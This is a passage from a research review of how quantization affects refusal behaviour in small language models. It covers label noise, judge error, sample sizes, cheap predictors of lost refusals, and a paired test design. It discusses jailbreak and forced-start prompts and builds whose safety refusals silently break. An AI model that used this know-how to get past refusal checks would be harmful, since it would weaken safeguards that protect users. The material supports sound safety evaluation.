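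The 95% interval for the rise in harmful compliance, 1.7 to 3.5 points, is narrower than the evidence justifies. The calculation assumes that quantization doesn't change the human-labelled rates within a group, so the interval leaves out much of the error that the equation describes. If harmful compliance within the groups were 2.6 points lower at 4 bits, the estimated rise would be zero. The 51 labelled replies from the 16-bit and 4-bit models put the difference at +4.9 points, but the interval, from −23.1 to +31.0, is too wide to show whether the rates within groups changed.

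The direction of the change is more certain, because WildGuard and the corrected detector agree on it for all eight models. But the three SmolLM2 models account for 86% of the pooled 4.7-point change, and four of the other five models changed by no more than 1.2 points. In Prasad and Pal's audit of larger models, the clearest exception to stable safety was also a SmolLM model.

### Labels that change when safety doesn't

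Noise is easier to measure than bias, because a tester can make a change that shouldn't matter and count the labels that flip. Kaya used 8-bit builds as that change, in the forced-start setting, where the tester supplies the first words of a compliant reply. The last column shows how often two runs of the original model disagreed when it sampled its words at random.

| Model | Likelihood loss, 8 bits | Labels changed, 8 bits | Shift, 8 bits (points) | Labels changed, 4 bits | Two runs of the original |
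|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.000 | 9.6% | +0.7 | 18.0% | 15.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.000 | 10.1% | −1.2 | 18.5% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.002 | 3.0% | −1.2 | 8.0% | – |

At 8 bits, likelihood hardly changed and none of the shifts was significant, yet 3.0–10.1% of the labels changed. Only 7–35% of the replies matched the original's token for token. Rerunning the same weights with greedy decoding gave identical text, so the software wasn't responsible. Kaya's explanation is that many forced-start replies are close to the boundary between complying and refusing, so a tiny error that changes an early token can turn a refusal into compliance or the reverse.

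Quantizing Llama to 4 bits changed about as many labels as sampling the original model twice on the same prompts. So a change in 18% of labels doesn't show that a quantized model is less safe, and a metric may fail to predict which labels change because the changes are close to random.

Xu and colleagues' main measure counts only lost refusals, which makes this noise look like damage. Random flips raise the count because new refusals don't offset the lost ones. With an 8-bit cache, Mixtral 8x7B had the same perplexity, 3.70, but lost 12 of its 120 refusals on HarmBench. It also gained eight, so its refusal rate fell by little more than a percentage point.

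*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) found an even closer balance in a 4-bit reward model, which scores replies during training. Of the model's 2,985 decisions, 60 became worse and 59 became better.

Some 8-bit methods are sensitive to the order of the prompts. Abbas and colleagues tested LLM.int8(), which rounds activations as well as weights. Shuffling the prompts changed which ones the software processed together, and this changed 35 of 520 labels for SmolLM2-1.7B at 8 bits but only one at 16 bits. The refusal rate still rose by 9.2 points in one order and 10.0 in the other, so the shift was much more stable than the individual labels.

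Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured similar effects in two models that pick from fixed options instead of writing replies. Restarting the server or changing the inference software, batch size or a computing routine altered at most 0.92% of 2,400 decisions. 8-bit quantization altered 0.9–2.1% of decisions, and 4-bit quantization altered 3.5–5.8%. Measurement noise is probably higher for chat models, because an early difference can grow during a reply.

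Kadadekar's audit compared builds that ran in different software, which could have affected the measured refusal rates. These results suggest that numerical differences between programs are far too small to explain refusal losses of 12 to 68 points. Kaya also found no significant difference in harmful replies between 16-bit originals running in two programs. Neither result rules out an effect from differences in prompt formatting.

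### When the judge and the human disagree

In the forced start, Qwen2.5-3B's 4-bit build gave harmful replies more often than the original. The increase was 6.2 percentage points by the judge's labels, 11.0 by Llama Guard's, and 19.4 by Kaya's own.

The likely cause is that Kaya cut every reply off at 128 tokens, a limit that 85% of the 4-bit build's replies reached. Many began like a refusal, started to comply and then were cut off. The judge tended to call a reply harmful only if it already contained harmful content, whereas Kaya counted a reply as harmful once it had clearly begun to deliver that content. The two disagreed on 27.9% of the truncated replies and 12.9% of the finished ones.

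The human figure isn't necessarily closer to the truth, because much of it rests on a small sample. Kaya labelled all 101 pairs of replies in which the judge had called just one reply harmful. Kaya found only the 4-bit model's reply harmful in 34 of these pairs, and only the original model's reply harmful in nine. These pairs account for (34 − 9)/562, or 4.4 points, of the shift. The other 15 points must come from pairs in which the judge gave both replies the same label.

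The judge found neither reply harmful in 393 pairs, and Kaya labelled 25 of them. Each labelled pair therefore represents nearly 16 prompts, or 2.8 points of shift, so a net difference of five pairs would account for almost all of the missing 15 points. This is why the interval is wide, from 6.0 to 33.4. The evidence for the direction of the shift is good, but its size is uncertain.

Truncation doesn't seem to have caused the shift. On a subset of 150 prompts, the judge's estimate of it was 4.0 points with the 128-token limit and 6.0 points with a limit three times as long.

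Judges can also err in the opposite direction. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judge models' verdicts with 6,442 human-verified labels in adversarial attack tests. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance, and they overstated how often the attacks succeeded.

Xu and colleagues found much better agreement. Their two annotators chose only between "refuse" and "comply" and agreed on 95% of 200 replies, and WildGuard matched the final labels on 94%. They report that using human labels raises Mistral 7B's share of lost refusals only from 15.2% to 15.5%. Two hundred replies across four models are too few for that much precision, but they make it unlikely that judge error explains a loss of 50 points.

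### How noise weakens a correlation

Suppose a researcher measures the KL divergence and refusal shift of many builds and correlates the two. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance between builds that reflects real differences. If the true correlation is $\rho$ and the two scores have reliabilities $R_x$ and $R_y$, the measured correlation will be about

$$r=\rho\sqrt{R_xR_y}$$

KL divergence averaged over many thousands of tokens has a reliability close to 1. If the safety score's reliability is 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 between the two appears as $0.8\times\sqrt{0.5}\approx0.57$. KL divergence then seems to explain about a third of the variance in safety, when it really explains nearly two-thirds.

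A reliability of 0.5 is realistic for good builds. With 18% churn and 450 prompts, the standard error of a shift is $\sqrt{0.18/450}$, or 2 points. If the true shifts in a group of 4-bit builds also have a standard deviation of 2 points, half the measured variance is noise. If the group includes enough broken builds to raise that standard deviation to 20 points, the reliability of the same test is 0.99. So a metric can seem to work across all builds and seem to fail among the good ones, even if its true correlation is the same in both groups.

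The formula can also rule out noise as the explanation. Abbas and colleagues scored multiple-choice questions in two common ways, by the probability of each full answer and by the letter the model chose. The measured effects of quantization had reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.84, so the two methods could correlate at up to about 0.77. Their actual correlation was 0.10, so they mostly measure different things. On a test of telling correct answers from hallucinated ones, SmolLM2-1.7B gained 9.8 points at 4 bits by one method and lost 13.6 by the other, and a single metric can't predict both changes.

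Noise doesn't explain Kaya's results for likelihood either. The shifts of the six Qwen2.5 builds in the forced start have a standard deviation of 3.3 points, and sampling error accounts for less than a third of that variance, so the reliability is about 0.7. Noise of that size would reduce a perfect correlation to 0.84, but the observed correlation between likelihood loss and shift is −0.2. Six builds are very few, but if the four main 4-bit formats had the same effect on Qwen2.5, differences as large as Kaya found between them would occur about once in 20,000 tests.

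### How many prompts a test needs

When the original and the build answer the same prompts, only the prompts whose labels change say anything about the shift. For churn $\psi$ and a true shift $\delta$, a test at the usual 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting the shift if the number of prompts is about

$$n=\frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{\psi}+0.84\sqrt{\psi-\delta^2}\big)^2}{\delta^2}$$

With 18% churn and a five-point shift, this gives about 560 prompts, almost exactly the number in Kaya's forced-start test. About 100 labels would change, roughly 64 in one direction and 36 in the other.

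| True shift | Prompts needed, 10% churn | Prompts needed, 18% churn |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 75 | 140 |
| 5 points | 310 | 560 |
| 2 points | 1,960 | 3,530 |

Judge errors raise these numbers. If they shrink a five-point shift to four, the test needs over half as many prompts again.

### Which findings are large enough to trust

The largest measured losses are too big to be chance. DeepSeek 7B's refusal rate fell 46 points with a 3-bit cache, which is also far more than plausible judge error could explain. Qwen 2.5 7B's refusal rate fell 89 points with a 4-bit cache, but its output was too broken for the labels to mean much.

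In Kadadekar's audit, the AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama 3.2 and Phi-2 lost between 21 and 68 points, well beyond noise. A second judge didn't change how the audit classified these losses, though no person has labelled the replies. The losses of 12 to 16 points in the Mistral 7B builds are less certain. For one Mistral build, the phrase search and the judge gave refusal rates 65 points apart, so a change in the wording of the replies could produce losses as large as those measured for Mistral.

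Among Kaya's 4-bit results, Llama's move towards refusal is the best supported. Llama Guard also detected it, and tripling the length limit left it almost unchanged. The evidence supports the direction of Qwen2.5's move towards harmful replies, but not its measured size. The 3.8-point rise for Qwen3 on jailbreak prompts is too small to trust.

The changes of up to 2.7 points in Kadadekar's Q4_K_M builds are also within measurement error. They amount to about six replies out of 220, and with 10% churn, a test with 220 replies can reliably detect only shifts of about six percentage points or more. The refusals Mistral 7B lost with a 4-bit cache are good evidence of churn, but not that the model became less safe.

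A small measured change doesn't show that a quantized model still refuses as often as the original. AdvBench could easily miss a real two-point drop in refusal rate, because detecting it would take roughly four to seven times as many prompts as the benchmark contains.

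## Do other cheap measurements predict safety better?

Publishers who can't rely on perplexity or average KL divergence could look for another measurement to replace a refusal test. It would have to require fewer resources than sending harmful requests to the build and counting the refusals, and work on builds its designers hadn't seen. The main candidates differ widely in both respects.

| Measurement | What a tester has to run | Evidence about refusal in chat models | Tried on new models or builds |
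|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence on harmful prompts | Both models on the same text | None | No |
| Margins in the original | The original on the prompts | Its weakest refusals break | Only in reward and decision models |
| Wording of refusals | The build's replies to harmful prompts | Flagged all ten failures in one audit | No |
| Refusal direction | Both models, with access to their activations | Mixed | No |
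| Per-Channel Reduction | Refusal tests of one layer at a time | Helps to choose a repair | One new model |

### Divergence at the start of a reply

The most obvious improvement is to measure KL divergence or token flips on harmful prompts, especially at the first few tokens of the reply. No published study seems to have compared these measurements with the loss of refusals in the same quantized models.

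The tools already exist. localbench measures divergence at every token of a chat-formatted prompt, including the last, where the model predicts the first token of the reply. Someone would only need to add harmful prompts and report that position separately. For later tokens, they could use the method from *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, which gave the original and the quantized model identical text up to each position of a reply to a mathematics problem, then compared their predictions there.

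A divergence measured on one kind of text can badly understate how many decisions change on another. *Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026) tested compressed versions of Laya, a small model that picks one of several named options. A 4-bit version flipped 4.3% of the original model's decisions on the kinds of question it was trained on, but 21.4% on questions from public benchmarks. Across all the compression methods tested, the median number of flips per unit of total variation was also higher on the benchmarks, at 1.75 compared with 0.81 on the familiar questions.

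Banterhearts' *Technical Report 146* (2026), from the project behind Kadadekar's audit, comes closest to a test on harmful prompts. The researchers ran 100 harmful prompts through the audit's eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds and their six original models. They recorded the entropy of the first reply token, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. They expected quantization to make models less certain about refusing. AWQ raised entropy in four of five builds, but GPTQ lowered it in five of six. For Llama 3.2 1B, entropy rose by 0.073 nats with AWQ and fell by 0.394 with GPTQ, although the refusal rate had dropped by more than 60 points in both builds.

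This is evidence against entropy as a predictor of safety, but it is little evidence about KL divergence. In the earlier example, a build swaps the 0.6 probability of refusing with the 0.4 probability of answering, which leaves entropy unchanged but raises KL divergence. The same runs produce the full distributions, so the researchers could calculate KL divergence with almost no extra computation.

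However, the first token doesn't always match the whole reply. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) checked whether the first token leaned towards refusal or compliance, then compared the result with labels for complete replies. For one model, the two agreed on 81% of 180 items. They agreed on 97% of items with a wide margin between refusal and compliance, but on only 70% in a group with margins close to zero. Quantization is most likely to change the outcome when the margin is small, so a first-token measurement may be least accurate on the items that matter most to a tester.

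A convincing test of divergence could work like this:

1. Collect several hundred harmful prompts, including some that disguise their purpose, and have the original reply to them.
2. Give each build the same prompts with the first ten tokens of the original's replies. At each position, measure KL divergence, total variation and token flips.
3. Record the change in the combined probability of tokens that open a refusal, keeping its sign, which KL divergence lacks.
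4. Let each build write its own replies to other harmful prompts, and measure the shift in its refusal rate.
5. Compare the measurements with the shifts among near-original builds, then check the result on models left out of the analysis.

Such a study would need more builds than most audits include. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with 80% power takes about 29 near-original builds, while Kadadekar's audit has 22 GGUF builds between Q8_0 and Q4_K_M.

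Some server operators who use speculative decoding can get a related number without running any test. In this method, a small draft model proposes tokens and a larger model accepts or rejects them. Felicio notes that, with sampling, the acceptance rate equals one minus the total variation between the two models. If the draft is a compressed copy of the larger model, the operator can therefore calculate the total variation between them on real traffic. Ordinary speculative decoding uses an unrelated draft model, though, and the acceptance rate is then a poor warning of safety loss. When Xu and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 7B as the larger model and quantized its cache to 4 bits, its refusal rate fell from 63.2% to zero, but the acceptance rate was 23.5%, which they consider plausible for normal operation.

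### Margins in the original

Before making any quantized build, a tester can run the original model over the prompts once and measure its margin on each one, meaning how close the decision is. The tester then expects the closest decisions to change.

Measuring margins works well for reward models, which score replies and prefer the one with the higher score. *The Vulnerability Window* defines the margin as the difference between two replies' scores and $\sigma$ as the standard deviation of the change in that difference after quantization. Across 30 combinations of model and 4-bit quantizer, 88.9–100% of the flipped decisions had a margin of less than $2\sigma$ before quantization. The noise model of margins predicts about 98% if small margins of every size are equally common, so the data fit it closely.

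The finding is more useful for some models than for others. For one reward model with 8 billion parameters, only 7% of decisions were within $2\sigma$, so a tester could focus on those. For another with 0.6 billion parameters and a coarser quantizer, 64% of decisions were within $2\sigma$, which narrows the search much less.

Other studies agree that close decisions change most:

- Khan and Tiwari ranked Laya's decisions by the original's margin. A decision that flipped at 4 bits had a smaller margin than one that didn't in 91% of comparisons.
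- In one of the two decision models that Blagojevich and Sunderland tested, the original gave its top option a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of questions. Those questions contained 90% of the Q4_K_M build's flips, which makes them about 46 times as likely to flip as the others.
- Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, tested 50 quantized models on social bias. Up to 21% of responses changed between biased and unbiased without any change in the overall score, and uncertain responses were 3–11 times as likely to change.

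None of these studies tested refusal, but Razan and Shivam (2026) did in a workshop paper on decision flips (summarised by Kaya). They compared the errors from real 4-bit quantization with random noise in the weights, using the margin at the first token of the reply. The refusals that were lost were those with the smallest margins in the original model, but more were lost than the noise model predicted.

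Chat models differ from reward models in ways that could weaken the prediction. *The Vulnerability Window* also covers three chat models that judge pairs of replies by choosing "A" or "B". For the weakest, Qwen2.5 3B with simple 4-bit rounding, the noise model predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did. Some of the flipped decisions had margins of three to five noise units, where the noise model predicts almost no flips.

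### From which decisions change to which way

Margins in the original model can't rank two builds of it, because those margins are the same for both. To estimate how many decisions a particular build will change, the tester has to run the build, and by then it may be easier to count the changes. *The Vulnerability Window* counted flips on a few hundred pairs and used that rate to predict the flip rate on the rest. With 200 problems for calibration, the prediction from the count was wrong by 0.99 percentage points on average, and the noise model's by 2.35. The noise model was much more accurate than the count when the new decisions were of a different kind, with an error of 0.59 points compared with 3.40.

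It doesn't predict whether quantization will make decisions better or worse, though. The 4-bit format NF4 made one family of reward models easier to fool with persuasive wrong answers, with 73 decisions becoming worse and 35 better. In another family, the same format made 13 decisions worse and 41 better.

Direction depends on how quantization changes the margins. Write $m$ for the original's margin and suppose that the build's margin is

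$$m'=cm+b+\varepsilon$$

where $c$ shrinks or stretches every margin, $b$ pushes them all the same way and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Shrinking alone can't flip anything, because $cm$ has the same sign as $m$ whenever $c$ is positive. It only brings decisions within reach of the noise. A push can change the refusal rate without any noise. If $m$ is refusal's lead, $c=0.8$ and $b=-0.5$, the build answers every prompt that the original refused with a margin below 0.625.

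Researchers disagree about which effect matters more. Kaya, Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) found in a study of sixteen models that quantization shrinks margins rather than adding random noise, and that it affects some kinds of decision more than others. Khan and Tiwari tested this on Laya and found a push instead of shrinkage. A straight line they fitted to the margins of some items under weight rounding predicted the flip rate on other items to within 1.1 points. In *The Vulnerability Window*, simple rounding did shrink margins, but allowing for both effects improved the predictions in only 17 of 30 cases. Nobody seems to have fitted $c$ and $b$ to refusals across many builds, though $b$ is what a publisher would most like to know.

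Measurements of the original model can also help predict which texts quantization will damage. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 3- and 4-bit methods on web text. The methods' errors on the same texts had an average correlation of 0.82, and the size of the original model's activations helped to predict those errors. But two methods can damage the same texts and still push refusals in opposite directions, so knowing which texts will be damaged isn't enough to predict safety either.

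Margins may be more useful for choosing test prompts than for replacing the test. If refusals behaved like the decisions that Blagojevich and Sunderland studied, a tester could run only the one-sixth of prompts with the narrowest margins and still find nine-tenths of the changes. But someone would first have to show that the first-token margin, which takes little compute, identifies those prompts in a chat model.

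### The wording of refusals

Kadadekar noticed that the builds that lost refusals also began to word them differently. The Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI) measures this change with four features:

- the share of openings that match the most common one, such as "I cannot";
- the number of different openings, relative to the number of replies;
- the entropy of the openings, which is higher when replies are spread more evenly over many of them;
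- the average length of the refusals in tokens.

For each build, Kadadekar calculates how far each feature has moved from its value in the original, $\Delta f_i$, and ignores the sign. A function $\phi_i$ rescales these changes so that the smallest in the study becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. The index is their weighted sum:

$$\mathrm{RTSI}=\sum_{i=1}^{4}w_i\,\phi_i(\Delta f_i)$$

Each weight $w_i$ is proportional to the size of the correlation between its feature and the loss of refusals. A build that phrases its refusals like the original model scores near zero. Any build that scores 0.10 or more goes on to a direct safety test.

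This rule flagged 22 of the 45 quantized builds, including all nine hidden dangers and the near-hidden one. The best single feature, the number of different openings, also flagged 22 builds, including nine of those ten.

The index caught ten out of ten, but on the same 45 builds that were used to set its weights and cutoff. Kadadekar recalculated the weights with each build left out in turn and got the same result. That check still used the features and cutoff chosen from the full sample, and other builds of the same model stayed in the sample. Kadadekar acknowledges the risk of overfitting and says the index needs to be recalibrated for other software.

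A publisher could also have caught all ten failures, without running anything, by flagging every AWQ, GPTQ, Q2_K and Q3_K_S build. Nine of the failures are in the first three formats, and the other is Q3_K_S. This much simpler rule would have flagged 23 builds instead of 22. It was also chosen after the results were known, and Kaya's results suggest that it wouldn't hold elsewhere. But because it also catches every failure here, ten out of ten on these builds is weak evidence for the index.

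The index also saves very little work, since it needs the build's replies to harmful prompts, and searching those replies for refusal phrases is as easy as measuring how they begin. *Technical Report 142*, from the same project, gives a correlation of 0.998 between the loss of refusals and the change in the rate of "hard" refusals. The correlations for the wording features are between 0.56 and 0.78 in absolute value. Kadadekar nevertheless reports that the change in refusal rate caught only eight of the ten failures, although each is classed as a failure because its refusal rate fell by at least 11 points. The refusal rate used to predict failures and the one used to define them probably come from different ways of detecting a refusal.

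The RTSI may still be useful as a check on a refusal detector that searches for phrases, because rewording that misleads the detector also raises the index. A high RTSI could mean that the build has stopped refusing or only that it refuses in other words, so a tester should have a person or a better judge read the replies.

### Signals inside the model

Some researchers have looked for signs of safety loss in the model's activations. They find the refusal direction by averaging the activations over harmful prompts and over harmless prompts, then subtracting one average from the other. They can then measure the cosine similarity between the original model's refusal direction and the quantized model's. A value of 1 means quantization hasn't changed the direction.

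Quantization barely changes the refusal direction. Kaya reports that Chhabra and Khalili (2025) found cosines above 0.99 for 8-bit and AWQ builds in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*. In Kadadekar's audit, the cosine was above 0.97 for all eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds. One of them was the GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points, so a high cosine doesn't guarantee that a build still refuses.

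The cosine could miss a drop in refusals if quantization shifts the activations of every prompt, harmful or not, by the same amount away from refusing. The average activations for harmful and harmless prompts then move together, so their difference stays the same and the cosine is exactly 1, even though the model may refuse far less.

Kadadekar tried three other internal signals, which didn't separate the hidden dangers from the other builds either. Two were the first-token entropy already described and the model's confidence in its first token. The third was the quantization error in "safety-associated" neurons, the 5% in each layer that respond most differently to harmful and harmless prompts. These neurons had 1.39 times as much error as the others, but their error was higher in safe and unsafe builds alike. According to Banterhearts, the ratio was slightly lower in the hidden dangers,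 at 1.34 compared with 1.50.

These null results are weaker than they look. The tests compared the seven builds that were hidden dangers with the other four, but two of those four had also lost refusals, along with quality. Kadadekar also correlated the signals with the RTSI rather than with the loss of refusals itself.

One signal, the length of the model's refusal direction, did differ between the groups. Builds of models with a shorter refusal direction were more likely to be hidden dangers (p = 0.036). The length was 4.7 for Llama 3.2 1B and 60.1 for Qwen2.5 7B, which kept its refusals better. But Phi-2 had the longest, at 72.3, and its GPTQ build lost 55 points. Lengths aren't directly comparable between models whose activations differ in scale, and the eleven builds come from only six models, so they provide only about six independent cases.

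For each prompt, Kaya projected the activations at the start of the reply onto the original model's refusal direction and compared the quantized build with the original. This measurement can detect a uniform shift. A lower projection should mean that the model refuses less.

| Build and setting | Change in projection | Change in compliance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4 bits, forced start | −0.80 | +6.2 |
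| Qwen2.5-3B, MXFP4, forced start | −0.61 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4 bits, free start | −1.42 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4 bits, free start | +0.13 | −10.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4 bits, forced start | +0.11 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, doubled error, free start | −0.33 | −17.8 |

The main 4-bit shifts had the expected signs, and the mirrored errors moved the projection the other way. But the MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5 had about three-quarters of the change in projection with no significant change in behaviour. The projection changed most in a setting where compliance didn't shift significantly, and the doubled error moved Llama's projection in the wrong direction.

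Across all the real and artificial builds, the Spearman correlation between the two changes was −0.44 for Qwen2.5 (15 builds) and −0.54 for Llama (14 builds), and only Llama's was significant. These correlations make the projection worth studying, especially since it can be positive or negative while KL divergence is never negative, but a publisher couldn't use it to approve a build.

### Per-Channel Reduction

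Per-Channel Reduction, which Xu and colleagues developed for quantized caches, is easy to mistake for a predictor of lost refusals. It helps to choose a repair after a test has already found the loss. The tester quantizes one layer at a time to find the layer that costs the most refusals, then quantizes that layer in two ways, with a single scale for the whole layer and with a separate scale for each channel. The measure is

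$$\mathrm{PCR}=1-\frac{\text{share of refusals lost with separate scales}}{\text{share of refusals lost with a single scale}}$$

The refusals lost in Xu and colleagues' experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B's first layer give a value of 1 − 110/427, or about 0.74. A high value means that outlier channels were drowning out the refusal signal, so finer scales should restore it. Xu and colleagues recommend using one scale for every 64 channels if the value is above 0.7, and keeping the critical layers at 16 bits if it is below 0.3. They combine the two methods if the value is in between or many layers lose refusals. Their main table puts Qwen between 0.3 and 0.7, so the recommendation may depend on the test's prompts or settings.

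The measure reportedly identified the right repair for all nine main models and for one new model from another family. But finding the critical layer takes at least 50 prompts per layer. For Qwen's 28 layers, that is 1,400 replies, well over twice as many as testing the whole model directly with AdvBench takes.

### The direct paired test

A publisher can instead measure refusal directly on the original and the build. Kaya's design, with a few practical additions, goes as follows:

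1. Give both models the same prompts with the same chat formatting, software and decoding settings. Include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, and harmless requests that sound dangerous or imitate a jailbreak.
2. Have a judge read each complete reply without knowing which model wrote it. A person should check a sample, including many of the prompts where the two labels differ.
3. Count the changes in each direction, and report the shift with its interval as well as the churn.
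4. Test whether the changes are lopsided. A split as uneven as the 54 to 13 in Llama's jailbreak results would occur by chance less than once in a million tests.
5. Run an 8-bit build in the same way, to see how many labels change when the weights barely do.

The 8-bit build should round only the weights. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, the 8-bit method also rounds activations, and one of the eight models, SmolLM2-1.7B, changed significantly even at 8 bits.

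Harmless prompts reveal over-refusal and also help show what quantization changed. If a build complies more often with both harmful and harmless prompts, it has probably become more compliant in general rather than worse at recognising harm. Kaya's 4-bit Qwen2.5 build continued more harmful replies after a forced start, and its refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts fell by 6.4 percentage points, though that drop wasn't significant after correction.

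To approve a build, the publisher needs evidence that any shift is small, not just the absence of a significant one. Kaya counts a build as equivalent to the original only if the 90% interval for the shift lies entirely within five points of zero. A publisher can choose a stricter limit but will need more prompts to meet it. Someone who tests twenty builds should also correct for the number of tests, since about one would show a significant shift by chance.

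Kaya's 562 forced-start requests and two sets of harmless prompts total 1,022 prompts, so at 128 tokens per reply, a build generates at most 131,000 tokens. localbench scores about 250,000 tokens to measure KL divergence. Generating a token takes longer than scoring one, and the replies also need judging, so the refusal test still takes more time and compute. But the publisher needs the original model's replies only once for all its builds, and they take up far less space than the predictions that llama.cpp saves. A substitute that requires replies to harmful prompts can save little more than the judging.
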